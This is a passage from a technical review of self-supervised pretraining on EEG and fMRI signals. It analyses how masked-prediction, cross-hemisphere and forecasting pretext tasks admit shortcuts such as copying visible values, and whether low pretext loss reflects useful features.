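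Kommineni and colleagues read the high person scores as a sign that the features hold mainly background, since the background varies from person to person. That inference is weaker. According to *Cross-Cohort Spectral-Temporal Dissociation in Frozen EEG Foundation-Model Representations* (2026), the audit by Lin and colleagues found that people were easy to identify from the features of pretrained EEG models, but that one of those models, REVE, depended very little on the background. This may be partly because REVE minimises absolute error, though its data and design also differ from those of the other models. Kommineni and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no model trained without reconstruction, so their results are stronger evidence of the bias than of its cause.

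### Copying the visible part

Masked prediction was meant to improve on plain reconstruction, but it can reduce to it when the loss also covers the part of the input that the encoder can see. The network can then get most of its score by copying that part, which is known as the identity shortcut. Suppose a task hides 15% of an EEG recording and scores the whole recording. A network that copies the visible 85% and outputs zero everywhere else has an R² of 0.85 without predicting anything. Its features can be just a rearrangement of the raw signal.

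Warner and colleagues cut the weight of the visible values to a tenth because their model learned to reproduce them extremely quickly. In the 15% example, this would lower the copying network's score from 0.85 to 0.36. They also applied a mask with probability 0.9 at first, so some examples had nothing hidden. After 250,000 steps, they raised the probability to 0.99 because the model had learned to reproduce the visible values perfectly.

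Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that scoring the visible part can help. In *MindAlign*, they pretrained an encoder that would later match EEG to the pictures a person was viewing. They replaced the hidden stretches with Gaussian noise and scored every stretch. Training on noisy EEG was steadier than when they scored only the hidden stretches, and they considered the features more consistent. The visible part is easy to reconstruct, so including it could plausibly steady early training. The finding does not contradict Warner and colleagues, who kept a tenth of the weight on the visible part. Neither group reports how much the choice changed scores on a downstream task.

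Masked prediction can also reduce to copying when the hidden values don't depend on the visible ones. *From Linearity to Non-Linearity* (Bisulco, Balestriero and colleagues, 2025) solves the linear masked autoencoder exactly, for a loss that covers both hidden and visible patches. A patch is a block of neighbouring values that a mask hides or shows as a unit. If values correlate only within patches, the masked autoencoder has the same solutions as an ordinary one, because it cannot predict the hidden patches and can only compress the visible ones.

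### What masking rewards

Scoring only the hidden values removes the option of copying, and in practice masking helps a great deal. Balestriero and LeCun cite ImageNet accuracy rising from about 50% without masking to 74% with it. Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, explain the improvement in a model simple enough to allow proofs. Each example consists of d values, and value number i is

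x_i = √(β/d)·λ·u_i + √γ_i·z_i

The first term is what the values share. In it, λ measures how strongly the shared feature is present in this example, u_i is how much value i reflects that feature, and β sets the feature's overall strength. The downstream label is the sign of λ. The second term is noise. Each z_i is a random number drawn independently for every value and example, while γ_i, the noise variance of value i, stays the same across examples. Some values are therefore always noisier than others, like readings from electrodes with poor contact.

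The researchers compare two linear networks, each with a single feature and with the same weights in the encoder and decoder. One sees every value and reproduces every value, which makes it equivalent to PCA. For the other, a mask hides each value with probability m, the masking ratio, and only the hidden values count in the loss. Write Σ for the covariance matrix of the values and r for the direction of the weights, scaled to length 1. In both networks, one term of the loss falls as the weights grow, in proportion to what the researchers call a reward:

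without masking: rᵀΣr

with masking: m(1 − m)·rᵀ(Σ − diag Σ)r

The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each value, and the other entries hold the covariances between values. Without masking, the loss rewards a direction for all the variance along it, whether or not different values share that variance. With masking, the diagonal drops out because a hidden value cannot help predict itself, so only covariances between different values count. The factor m(1 − m) is the probability that a given value is hidden while another is visible. The loss also contains a penalty that grows faster than the reward and limits the network's reliance on noisy inputs.

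From this they prove a separation between the two networks as the number of examples n and the number of values d grow together. Once the ratio n/d is above some finite level, the alignment between the masked network's weights and u stays above a fixed positive bound. For PCA, the alignment shrinks to zero at every ratio.

The proof assumes that noise variance differs between values, and PCA fails because of this difference. If every value had the same noise variance, noise would contribute equally in every direction and could not pull PCA away from the signal. In that case, theory predicts that both networks start to find the feature at the same amount of data, n/d = 1/β². With unequal noise, PCA fails if the noise variances have no upper limit, because a few extremely noisy values then dominate the leading component. If there is a limit, PCA can still fail when the signal is too weak to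 stand out from the noisiest values, but it would also find a strong enough signal. To make the mathematics tractable, the proof also requires a minimum amount of noise in every value and averages exactly over all possible masks.

For EEG, the most important assumption is that noise is independent across values. If it holds, visible values cannot predict the noise in a hidden value, so everything they can predict is useful. Volume conduction breaks this assumption. A blink, a slow drift or the background activity of a large patch of cortex reaches many electrodes at once, so the visible electrodes predict it very well.

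An example with five values shows the consequence. Values 1 and 2 share a useful signal, and each has variance 1.5, with a covariance of 1. Values 3 and 4 share a local nuisance, and each has variance 10, with a covariance of 9. Value 5 has only private noise, with variance 25. The pairs are independent of each other and of value 5. If value 2 is visible, the best prediction of value 1 is value 2 divided by 1.5, which lowers the squared error by 1²/1.5 = 0.67. Predicting value 3 from value 4 in the same way lowers the squared error by 9²/10 = 8.1. The table also gives the two rewards for a feature that weights the members of a pair equally, omitting the common factor m(1 − m).

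| Values | Reward without masking | Reward with masking | Error removed per hidden value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, useful signal | 2.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 and 4, local nuisance | 19 | 9 | 8.1 |
| 5, private noise | 25 | 0 | 0 |

A network with one feature and no masking stores value 5, which is pure noise. Masking removes the benefit of storing private noise but not of storing correlated nuisance, so the network stores the nuisance instead. The useful signal ranks last without masking and a distant second with it. A real encoder has hundreds of features and could store both pairs, but the signal accounts for only 1.3 of the 17.5 units of error that the network can remove by doing so. A network could therefore fail to store the signal and still look well trained.

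Medina Moreira and colleagues also asked whether it matters that training normally draws a new mask each time an example comes round. For weak signals, their calculation says that reusing a fixed set of K masks per example multiplies the data needed by

1 + (1/K)·(1/(2m(1 − m)) − 1)

At a masking ratio of 75%, training with a single fixed mask needs about 2.7 times as much data as training with fresh masks, and training with ten fixed masks needs about 1.2 times as much. The formula comes from the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but simulations agree with its predictions. In a trial with a language model, the average score over eight language tests was 62.7 with one mask per text, 65.8 with ten and 66.4 with fresh masks. For images, the advantage of more masks shrank when training also cropped and flipped the pictures at random, because the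 same mask then covers different content each time. With more masks, a model needs less data to learn the correlations the loss favours, but the loss still favours the same ones, so more masks would not help the model learn the useful signal in the five-value example.

### How far a prediction has to reach

Masking neighbouring values together could also solve this problem. Suppose the nuisance links values 3 and 4, which are adjacent, and the signal links values 1 and 2, which are far apart. Value 4 would then always be hidden when the network has to predict value 3, so learning the nuisance would no longer help, but learning the signal still would. This is the argument for masking whole patches, and for masking many of them.

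How far a prediction has to reach depends on the patch size and the masking ratio. Along a line, if a mask hides each patch at random with probability m, the average run of hidden patches is 1/(1 − m) patches long. That is 4 patches at 75%, the ratio Medina Moreira and colleagues used in their reference run on photographs, and 10 patches at 90%. In the autoregressive signal, with ρ = 0.95 and visible values on both sides, the best interpolation gives these averages over the hidden stretch:

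| Hidden stretch | Length in values | Average R² |
|---|---|---|
| One single value | 1 | 0.95 |
| One patch of 16 | 16 | 0.71 |
| Four patches of 16 in a row | 64 | 0.29 |
| Ten patches of 16 in a row | 160 | 0.12 |

Local interpolation is easier in images because a hidden square has neighbours on four sides. With random masking at 75%, about 68% of the hidden squares share an edge with a visible one (1 − 0.75⁴), and at 90% about 34% do. A high masking ratio therefore reduces local interpolation considerably but leaves many places where it works.

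Bisulco and colleagues fitted a linear masked autoencoder to artificial data in which correlation fades with distance. Each input had 32 values in four patches of 8, with half of the patches hidden. An ordinary autoencoder trained on the same data learned waves of different frequencies. The masked one put its largest weights on the values at the edges of the patches, which correlate most strongly with the neighbouring patches and are therefore the values an interpolator needs. On small photographs, the linear network used more distant pixels as the patch size or the masking ratio rose.

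Deep networks only partly followed this. Bisulco and colleagues trained vision transformers and measured how strongly each input pixel affected a given output pixel. Larger patches spread this influence over a wider area, but the masking ratio had a much weaker effect. Early in training, the networks relied on pixels close to the target, and the area widened as training went on. The pixels they used also came to depend on the image. To reconstruct part of a horse, for instance, one network used the shirt of a person in the picture. These networks seem to learn local interpolation first, and longer training can take them beyond it when the image contains other useful information.

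Predicting over longer distances did not reliably produce better features. On the same photographs, reconstruction was best with small patches and low masking ratios, as expected. A linear probe did best with small patches and a high ratio, and the best ratio fell as patches grew. In a separate test, adding decoder layers lowered the reconstruction error without a matching gain in probe accuracy. Balestriero and LeCun's linear analysis also found that results depended on the data. Masking brought reconstruction closer to classification on photographs in 100 classes, but on handwritten digits, where the two already agreed, almost every mask reduced the agreement. The best patch size also differed between datasets. Without labels from the downstream task, there is no obvious way to choose these settings.

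Distance is also a poor guide to whether a shortcut remains in EEG, because nuisance correlations extend far across the scalp. Warner and colleagues deleted all the electrodes in one region of the scalp and reconstructed them from the other seven regions. On a sleep dataset, their model's error for the parietal region, towards the back of the head, was 11% of the signal's energy, compared with 10.5% for spherical-spline interpolation. Even with the whole region hidden, interpolation based on the geometry of the head nearly solved the task. For the left temporal region, at the side of the head, the model's error was 39% and the spline's was 72%, so the network did learn something there beyond the spline, though not necessarily anything about sleep.

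A task can also become impossible. Some of Warner and colleagues' masks kept only the electrodes of a consumer headset, so the model could have to reconstruct 256 channels from four. The loss on these and other sparse layouts stopped falling while it was still high, and the researchers dropped these layouts for the last 140,000 training steps. They suspect that the masks had removed the information needed for a good reconstruction. Reconstruction accuracy and usefulness for downstream tasks also diverged during development, and the researchers now doubt that pure reconstruction is the best objective for learning features. They suspect that their diffusion decoder caused much of this divergence.

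### Where masking separates signal from noise

A case from functional MRI comes much closer to the theorem's assumptions. In *Scaling Vision Transformers for Functional MRI with Flat Maps*, Lane, Tripathy and colleagues (2026) flattened the surface of the cortex into a two-dimensional map, so that each recording becomes a video. They trained a masked autoencoder, CortexMAE, on 2,100 hours of these videos, in 16-second clips with 90% of each clip hidden. To denoise a clip, they reconstructed it 100 times with different random masks and averaged the predictions for the hidden patches. The average kept the large-scale patterns of activity and their changes over time, but not the unstructured noise, which could not be predicted from the visible patches.

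Here the predictable part was also useful. A probe on the frozen encoder identified which of 21 conditions a person was in, such as listening to a story or tapping a finger, with 98.9% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for a baseline built from the correlations between brain regions. When the task was to identify which of 24 categories of picture a person was viewing, the probe scored 31.0% and the baseline 7.4%. The probe was tested on people it had not been trained on. Results were weaker for lasting traits. On four datasets for diagnosing conditions such as autism and Alzheimer's disease, neither CortexMAE nor any of six earlier models reliably beat the baseline, though samples of a few hundred people make small differences hard to detect.

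With patches hidden at random, accuracy on the picture task rose from 25.7% at a masking ratio of 50% to 29.8% at 90%, roughly as the theory suggests. Accuracy also rose as patches were shortened in time, from 27.6% at 16 frames to 32.9% at 2 frames, but fell to 31.9% with single frames. These results agree with Bisulco and colleagues' preference for small patches and heavy masking.

Lane and colleagues also tested whether the largest components hinder learning from fMRI, as Balestriero and LeCun found they do for photographs. A few broad patterns explain most of the variance in fMRI, so the researchers removed the leading ones from the reconstruction target. Removing two gave 32.1%, against 31.4% for the standard model, a difference within the noise. Removing eight lowered the score to 24.6%. Some of the high-variance structure was evidently worth learning, so the result for photographs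 does not carry over to every kind of signal.

The success also depended on how the researchers prepared the data. The changes in fMRI that reflect brain activity are only 1–2% of the image's brightness, and the rest is mostly fixed differences between pieces of tissue. Lane and colleagues normally rescale every point on the map over time, which removes the fixed differences, and then rescale every frame. When they trained the same network with the same masking but without these two steps, accuracy on the 21 conditions fell from 98.8% to 16.1%, slightly below the accuracy of always guessing the most common condition. The fixed brightness of the tissue is predictable from the visible patches but is unrelated to what the person is doing. The probes for age and sex lost much less, since fixed anatomy helps predict both.

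## Predicting one hemisphere from the other, and forecasting

Even heavy random masking leaves many hidden patches next to a visible one. Cross-hemisphere prediction and forecasting instead hide data in a single block, so most hidden values are far from the nearest visible one, but both tasks still have shortcuts.

### Predicting the left side from the right

In the EEG version of cross-hemisphere prediction, the encoder receives the channels from the right side of the head and the decoder predicts the left-side channels at the same moments. The fMRI version uses brain regions instead of channels. The task is attractive because the hemispheres are roughly symmetric and connected by a bundle of nerve fibres, the corpus callosum, so their signals are related but not identical. One might hope that a network can predict one side from the other only by learning how they work together, which changes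 with sleep, illness and activity.

The simplest shortcut is to copy the signal from the mirror-image location, because signals in mirror-image regions tend to rise and fall together. In *BrainCast*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to forecast fMRI signals from 268 brain regions and mapped the regions it weighted most heavily. The map was nearly symmetric and emphasised mirror-image regions for people at rest, but the symmetry disappeared for people doing tasks.

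To see what copying leaves out, write the signal at a left electrode as c + d and the signal at its mirror image on the right as c − d. Here c is what the two sides share and d is how they differ. Suppose c has variance 0.9, d has variance 0.1 and the two are independent. Each electrode then has variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The best linear prediction of the left signal is 0.8 times the right one, which gives an R² of 0.64. The error is

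(c + d) − 0.8(c − d) = 0.2c + 1.8d

The network's prediction error has a variance of 0.36, of which 0.324, or 90%, comes from d, the difference between the hemispheres.

That difference matters for motor imagery. Imagining a left-hand movement weakens the brain's rhythms mainly over the right side of the head, and imagining a right-hand movement weakens them mainly over the left. The encoder receives all of one side, so its features could register a weak rhythm there. But a rhythm can also weaken on both sides at once, for example when a person opens their eyes, and the pretext task doesn't give the encoder the other side for comparison.

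Near the midline, volume conduction makes the task easier, since a left and a right electrode can sit a few centimetres apart and pick up many of the same sources. A shared reference makes it easier at every electrode, even if the hemispheres have nothing in common. Suppose the potentials at all electrodes, including the reference, are independent with variance 1, and that 30 right-hand channels are visible. Averaging these channels mostly cancels their own potentials and leaves a good estimate of the reference, which is also part of every hidden channel. The best linear rule then explains 30/62, or 48%, of the variance of each left-hand channel. The fMRI counterpart is the global signal, the average over the whole brain, which varies partly with breathing and head movement. The visible half gives a good estimate of the global signal, which predicts part of the signal in every hidden region.

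Few studies train a network on exactly this task, so the evidence for these shortcuts is mostly indirect. Researchers do use the mirror image to fill in missing data. *Now You Have My Healthy Attention* (2026) describes a network that completes a missing region of a structural MRI scan. The network receives the incomplete scan, a mirrored copy that supplies a candidate value for each missing point, and a map showing which candidates come from observed tissue. Copying is acceptable there because the goal is a plausible scan, but in a pretext task it would lower the loss without requiring useful features.

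The fMRI experiment closest to predicting one hemisphere from the other hid whole brain regions. Zhou, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Pre-training Tasks for an fMRI Time-series Transformer in Autism Detection*, used recordings of 886 people, about half of them with autism, averaged within each of 116 regions. One pretext task hid the entire time course of randomly chosen regions, another hid every region at randomly chosen moments, and a third hid scattered points. The region masks covered a quarter or half of the regions, so the matching region in the opposite hemisphere stayed visible about 75% or 50% of the time.

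Scattered masking had the lowest reconstruction error, 0.109 against 0.136 for the other two. The researchers then froze the encoder, trained a classifier to detect autism, and measured the classifier's area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With all the training data, the three tasks gave nearly the same AUC, between 0.72 and 0.73. On a second dataset of 282 people, hiding whole regions gave 0.65, against 0.61 for hiding scattered points and 0.60 for hiding moments. So the task with the lowest error did not produce the best features, and predicting regions from other regions was, if anything, better. However, the loss compared whole sequences, so copying the visible values lowered it in all three tasks. The baseline was a smaller network trained on the labels from scratch, so the results don't show how well an untrained encoder of the same size would have done.

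### A symmetry task for EEG

In *Domain-guided Self-supervision of EEG Data Improves Downstream Classification Performance and Generalizability*, Wagh, Wei and colleagues (2021) built a pretext task on hemispheric symmetry, without masking or predicting any signal. They turned each ten-second stretch of EEG into seven scalp maps, one for each frequency band, showing the band's strength at each location. They then made two altered versions of the maps, one randomly flipped left to right and the other with random noise added, and trained the encoder to give both versions the same features.

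The loss comes from Barlow Twins, a non-contrastive method. Let C_ij be the correlation, over a batch of examples, between feature i of the first version and feature j of the second. Training minimises

Σᵢ (1 − C_ii)² + λ·Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} C_ij²

The first term makes each feature agree across the two versions. The second keeps different features uncorrelated, which prevents collapse, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

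An encoder that met this objective perfectly would produce the same features for a map and its mirror image. These features could show that one side of the brain is slower than the other, but not which side, so they could not distinguish left-hand from right-hand movements. Wagh and colleagues hoped that pretraining would help detect abnormal asymmetries, which is possible as long as the side does not matter. In people whose maps are nearly symmetric, the flip changes little, and the task is close to learning to ignore added noise.

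The researchers pretrained an encoder on clinical EEG from 2,095 patients. Besides the symmetry task, they trained it to predict the ratio of slow to fast activity and to give people of similar age similar features. They then fine-tuned it on labels from the same collection and from a separate set of healthy volunteers. The table gives AUCs.

| Pretraining | Patients: abnormal EEG | Patients: age group | Patients: sex | Volunteers: eyes open or closed | Volunteers: age group | Volunteers: sex |
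|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (linear classifier on spectra) | 0.884 | 0.741 | 0.675 | 0.888 | 0.949 | 0.646 |
| Symmetry only | 0.910 | 0.771 | 0.648 | 0.885 | 0.970 | 0.740 |
| Slow-to-fast ratio only | 0.918 | 0.797 | 0.696 | 0.892 | 0.972 | 0.725 |
| Ratio and age | 0.913 | 0.784 | 0.675 | 0.878 | 0.987 | 0.704 |
| All three | 0.907 | 0.748 | 0.638 | 0.870 | 0.984 | 0.803 |

The symmetry task alone beat the linear classifier on four of the six problems. Predicting the slow-to-fast ratio, a single number computed from the spectrum, beat the symmetry task on five. Adding symmetry to the other two tasks lowered five scores slightly and raised the sixth from 0.704 to 0.803. These results don't isolate the effect of pretraining, because Wagh and colleagues did not train the same network from random weights, and fine-tuning could account for much of the performance.

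### Deleting one region of the scalp

The region-deletion test by Warner and colleagues suggests how well the rest of the scalp predicts a missing region. They deleted only one of eight regions at a time, so the mirror image of the deleted region always stayed visible. The table gives the errors of their model and of spherical-spline interpolation on two datasets, divided by signal energy, so an error of 1 is no better than predicting zero.

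| Deleted region | Sleep: model | Sleep: spline | AAD: model | AAD: spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left occipital (back of the head) | 0.091 | 0.184 | 1.001 | 1.064 |
| Right occipital | 0.079 | 0.212 | 1.004 | 1.017 |
| Left temporal (side of the head) | 0.393 | 0.718 | 0.998 | 1.030 |
| Right temporal | 0.368 | 0.800 | 0.767 | 1.311 |
| Left frontal | 0.241 | 0.547 | 0.798 | 1.233 |
| Right frontal | 0.210 | 0.453 | 0.330 | 0.753 |

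With the left occipital electrodes missing from the sleep recordings, the spline alone recovered 82% of the energy, and the model removed about half of the remaining error. This low error does not show that the network used any link between the hemispheres, because the left and right occipital regions meet at the back of the head, so the mirror-image electrodes are also close neighbours. The temporal regions are a better test, since they lie on opposite sides of the head. If mirror-image synchrony were enough on its own, the model should reconstruct them about as well as the occipital regions, but its error was more than four times as large. This comparison is only suggestive, because temporal electrodes also sit at the edge of the cap, where they have fewer neighbours and pick up more noise from the jaw muscles. A cleaner test would compare deleting a region and its mirror image with deleting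 the same region and another region of the same size.

The AAD dataset shows how much the answer depends on the recordings. The model's error was close to 0.80 for the left frontal region but 0.33 for the right, and for both occipital regions it did no better than predicting zero. Distance cannot be the main reason for the high errors, because deleting only a fifth of the electrodes at random gave an error of 0.89. The channels in this dataset evidently share little information that the model can use.

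### How far ahead the last value is enough

The easiest ways to forecast are to copy the last value (persistence) or to take a weighted sum of a few past values (autoregression). Whether these are enough depends on how far ahead the network has to predict (the horizon), measured in seconds rather than samples.

For a first-order autoregressive signal whose autocorrelation falls to 0.37 after 100 milliseconds, the table shows the best possible R² for predicting the next sample and the value 100 milliseconds ahead.

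| Sampling rate | Time to next sample | R², next sample | Samples in 100 ms | R², 100 ms ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Hz | 1 ms | 0.98 | 100 | 0.14 |
| 250 Hz | 4 ms | 0.92 | 25 | 0.14 |
| 100 Hz | 10 ms | 0.82 | 10 | 0.14 |
| 20 Hz | 50 ms | 0.37 | 2 | 0.14 |

A model that forecasts the next sample therefore scores much better at 1,000 Hz than at 100 Hz, although the signal is the same. Most EEG models predict a whole patch at a time, which changes the scores but doesn't remove the shortcut. For the next full second of this signal, the best possible R² is 0.05, and half of that comes from the first 35 milliseconds, where the last observed value still helps.

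Rhythms bring a different shortcut, because a signal that repeats is predictable far ahead. For a perfectly regular wave of angular frequency ω per sample, the rule

x_{t+1} = 2·cos(ω)·x_t − x_{t−1}

predicts every future value from two past ones. Real brain rhythms drift and fade. Suppose a 10 Hz rhythm has a correlation of e^(−h/0.5)·cos(2π·10·h) with itself h seconds later. At 50 milliseconds, half a cycle ahead, the correlation is −0.90. Copying the last value gives an error of 3.8, far worse than the error of 1 for predicting zero. Multiplying the last value by −0.90 gives an R² of 0.82. A network that had learned only the length of a cycle would beat persistence by an enormous margin here, so signals with strong rhythms need a baseline that includes periodicity.

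Cycle length can be useful to learn. Brain rhythms slow with age and change with sleep, so an encoder that represents them could help with downstream tasks involving age or sleep. It would help much less where the label depends on a brief response to an event or on which side of the head the rhythm weakens.

### Comparing a forecaster with a linear rule

A fair comparison gives the linear model the same past values and horizon as the network. It scores each horizon separately, since an average can hide the point beyond which the network no longer beats the linear model. It should also use a good linear model. Gao and colleagues gave their network, BrainCast, 140 fMRI frames of resting-state signal and had it predict the next 20, about 14.5 seconds. Its mean squared error was 0.380, which is 28% lower than the 0.529 of DLinear, a standard linear forecaster, but only 7% lower than the 0.407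 of Amplifier, which they also class as a linear model. PatchTST, a transformer that forecasts each region from its own past only, scored 0.394. Exchanging information between regions therefore gave little advantage over the best model that lacks it, although removing the module for it did make BrainCast worse. The comparison has no persistence baseline.

Filtering the data can also make forecasting easier. Gao and colleagues kept only frequencies between 0.01 and 0.1 Hz, so the signals can change only slowly. Over 14.5 seconds, such a signal has roughly 2 × 0.09 × 14.5 ≈ 2.6 independent values, so two or three numbers per region nearly determine the 20 frames that the network predicts. Filters for finished recordings also usually run both forwards and backwards in time. If this one did, the last visible frames already contain a trace of the hidden ones. A linear model can exploit that as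 well as a network can, which is another reason to include a strong linear model in the comparison.

### Forecast error and feature quality

Good forecasts and good features do not reliably go together. Major, Razmadze and Shavit (2026), in *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?*, measured both with the same frozen encoders. They pretrained one transformer design with seven methods, including next-patch forecasting and masked reconstruction, on about 680,000 series from many fields. They fitted a linear probe for each downstream dataset and compared it with the same probe on a randomly initialized encoder.

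The pretrained encoders beat the random encoder in 29 of 63 classification comparisons, but in only 9 of 49 forecasting comparisons. This is probably because a random encoder passes on most of its input in scrambled form, and a linear layer on top can then act as a linear forecaster. LeJEPA, a method that compares features rather than raw values, had the highest probe accuracy on five of the nine classification datasets. It was far worse than the random encoder on forecasting, with up to twice the error, so a ranking by forecast error would have put the best features for classification near the bottom.

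Jain, Kar and colleagues (2026) tested two models that other groups had pretrained purely to forecast, Reverso with 2.6 million parameters and Chronos-Bolt with 205 million, in *Big Models, Small Gains*. They froze both models, trained classifiers on their features for six large datasets, one of them EEG, and compared the results with those from copies of the models with random weights. On the five other datasets, the pretrained features beat the random ones in every comparison, by up to 23 percentage points. On the EEG dataset, the gain was 4 points or less and reliable in only two of six comparisons.

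Even where pretraining helped, simpler methods did as well or better. The strongest baselines extract features with random filters or simple summaries and need no pretraining. The best frozen forecaster performed worse than the best baseline in 15 of 17 settings and tied in the other two, both on EEG. Part of the gap arose because both forecasters rescale each input, which discards its amplitude. Adding back simple amplitude statistics recovered 6 to 9 points on one dataset of smartphone movements.

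In the same study, Jain and colleagues gave one of the baselines an extra input, the error of Reverso's forecast at each moment. As a control they used the first difference, x_t − x_{t−1}, which is the error of persistence, or copying the last value. In all 12 settings the forecast error gave lower average accuracy than the first difference, and computing it took between 40 minutes and 2.7 hours of GPU time instead of seconds. Whatever Reverso had learned beyond persistence, its errors did not help the classifier more than persistence errors did. The study used a single random copy of each model, which is a weakness, but this result does not depend on that copy.

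Some evidence favours forecasters. *When, Not How Much* (2026) studies rare events in records such as shop sales and taxi trips. A linear probe on the frozen features ranked the events better than the model's own forecast in 29 of 30 combinations of model and dataset, so a forecaster's features can hold information that its single best guess leaves out. On web traffic, though, every linear probe did worse than a decision-tree model trained on the raw data.

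### Frame order in video

Besides forecasting frames, another way to use time in video is to disturb the order of the frames and train a network to find the disturbance. Dave, Jenni and Shah (2023), in *No More Shortcuts*, found that a network can solve this task using only a tiny part of the picture, even though the task seems to require an understanding of how people and objects move.

They used two tasks on clips of eight frames. In the first, they replaced up to half of the frames with frames from other moments, and the network had to identify the replacements. In the second, they skipped ahead by 1, 4 or 8 frames at each step, and the network had to predict which. They trained one network on full frames of 224×224 pixels and another on patches of 32×32 pixels, which cover 2% of the picture. They ran each comparison twice, first with the same cropping for every frame of a clip, then with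 each frame cropped and resized independently.

| Input | Cropping | Out-of-place frames (mean average precision) | Skip size (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full frame | Same for all frames | 87.6% | 57.9% |
| 32×32 patch | Same for all frames | 78.2% | 52.3% |
| Full frame | Different for each frame | 84.1% | 56.8% |
| 32×32 patch | Different for each frame | 26.1% | 33.1% |

When every frame was cropped in the same way, the patch network did nearly as well as the full-frame network. A small patch changes gradually from frame to frame (autocorrelation), so a frame from the wrong moment appears as a jump, and the size of the change indicates the skip. When each frame was cropped independently, the patch came from a slightly different part of the scene each time, and the patch network fell to chance, about 25% on the first task and 33% on the second. The full-frame network lost only a few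 points, so the scene as a whole still contained enough information to solve both tasks.

Closing the shortcut also improved the features. Dave and colleagues trained linear probes to recognise human actions in two standard video collections, UCF101 and HMDB51. The probes reached 85.3% and 52.4% without the order tasks, 87.8% and 55.6% with the tasks and the shortcut still available, and 89.9% and 58.7% with the shortcut closed. The tasks therefore gave about half of their full gain even with the shortcut available, so a network may still learn something useful from a task it can solve locally.

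Making the task harder helped only up to a point. Replacement frames from within 64 frames of the correct position gave the best probe results. Restricting them to within 8 frames lowered the pretext score from 74.4% to 61.2% and the HMDB51 probe from 58.7% to 56.7%, presumably because neighbouring frames are so similar that the correct answer often can't be identified. Requiring them to be at least 8 frames away made the task easier, and the probe dropped to 56.5%.

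This idea does not carry over easily to EEG. *Uncovering the structure of clinical EEG signals with self-supervised learning* points out that two nearby windows look alike and typically contain no physiological clue about which came first. The order of frames is clear in a video of a person jumping, but ongoing EEG looks much the same played backwards.

### Next-word prediction as a counterexample

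Large language models also learn by forecasting, predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Text has local shortcuts as well, since "the" often follows "of", and a table of common word sequences predicts far better than chance. But the features learned this way support translation, question answering and programming, so a local shortcut alone does not ruin a forecasting task. Major and colleagues call the transfer of self-supervised features well established in language and less clear for time series.

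The first-order autoregressive signal and English differ in the loss that remains once a network has learned the local statistics. A network that represents longer-range structure may be able to reduce some of this loss, but the rest is irreducible because nothing in the input predicts it. The reducible part is zero in the autoregressive signal and large in English. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that the statistics of three-letter sequences leave about 3.1 bits of uncertainty about the next letter. For people who had read about a hundred letters of the text, he estimated between 0.6 and 1.3 bits. More than half of the uncertainty left by the local statistics was therefore still predictable, and readers predict it from grammar and what the passage is about. A network has to represent these to lower its loss further, and downstream language tasks need them too.

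Suppose we repeated every word of a book a hundred times. A network would first learn to copy the previous word, which would be right 99% of the time. It would then learn to count to a hundred, and its loss on the repeats would fall to zero. All the remaining loss would come from the first copy of each new word, which is as hard to predict as in the original book. Training would be slower, but the network would still learn the same things as it would from the original.

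EEG sampled hundreds of times a second resembles the repeated book only in the first stage, when the model learns to copy. After that, the remaining loss consists mostly of new noise and background activity that the past does not determine. A masked-prediction experiment by Maye-Lasserre and colleagues suggests how little is left to learn. They pretrained one encoder on real EEG and another on altered EEG that kept only the strength of each frequency and how channels share it. On real recordings, the two reached an R² of 0.657 and 0.648 respectively, so everything else in the signal improved that network's R² by less than 0.01. The gain could be larger in forecasting or with a much larger network.

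The two kinds of loss add to the difference. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and its loss is −log p for the word that occurs, so getting the topic wrong raises the loss at almost every content word. Under squared error, missing a weak component barely raises the loss, even if the label depends on that component.

Even when data contain reducible structure, a model may not learn much more of it as training data grow. Inspired by large language models, Jiang (2026), in *Inferring Spatiotemporal Structure through Self-Supervised Learning*, pretrained transformers on electrode recordings from many sessions with mice. Pretraining improved predictions of neural activity, but the benefit grew only modestly with scale. Jiang found that differences between brain regions and between recording sessions strongly limited transfer. Unlike English books, which share a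 vocabulary and a grammar, two sessions may record different neurons in different parts of the brain, so what a network learns from one session may not lower its loss on the next.

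## What fast convergence and insensitivity to settings show

Engineers who train on correlated signals often see the pretext loss drop steeply in the first few percent of training and then barely move. They change the learning rate, enlarge the network or hide a different share of the input, and the loss settles at about the same level. It is tempting to conclude that the network has taken a shortcut. The argument has four steps:

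1. Networks learn the simplest predictive features first.
2. If the loss falls quickly, simple features of this kind must have brought it down.
3. If runs with different settings stop at the same level, they have all found the same features.
4. Those features are not the ones the downstream task needs.

The evidence for the learning order is fairly good, but the other steps in the argument fail often enough that the shape of the loss curve is not enough to determine whether a model has learned a shortcut.

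### What a network learns first

A small regression shows why a network learns strong features first. Suppose the target is t = x₁ + x₂, where the inputs are independent, with variances 1 and 0.01. A network with one weight per input starts with both weights at 0, and both should reach 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error in a weight by 1 − 0.2 × (the variance of its input), which is 0.8 for x₁ and 0.998 for x₂. The first weight gets 90% of the way in about 10 steps, and the second in about 1,150. After 50 steps the loss has fallen from 1.01 to 0.008, so training looks finished on a plot of the loss, but the weight on x₂ has covered less than a tenth of its distance.

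Doubling the learning rate would roughly halve both times and leave the final loss unchanged. In a problem like this, every stable learning rate leads to the same minimum, so agreement between runs with different learning rates is weak evidence of anything.

Real EEG follows a similar order. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues measured reconstruction R² separately for each frequency band at one encoder's saved checkpoints. After 90,000 training windows, the encoder could reconstruct only the slowest activity, from 0 to 4 Hz, with an R² of 0.32. After 1.4 million windows, 7% of their standard training budget of 20.8 million, R² had completed 90% of its rise in every band. Balestriero and LeCun saw the same order in photographs, and Minderer and colleagues rely on it in their method for removing shortcuts.

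Extra training hardly helped masked prediction on EEG, which also counters the defence that the network learns slow waves first and only needs more time to learn the faster rhythms of motor imagery. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues trained for 9.5 times the standard amount. The R² between 8 and 30 Hz, the range that matters for imagined movement, went from 0.485 to 0.478. A probe for imagined movement went from a κ of 0.126 to 0.144, while a small network trained on the labels reached 0.395.

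### Why different runs stop at the same level

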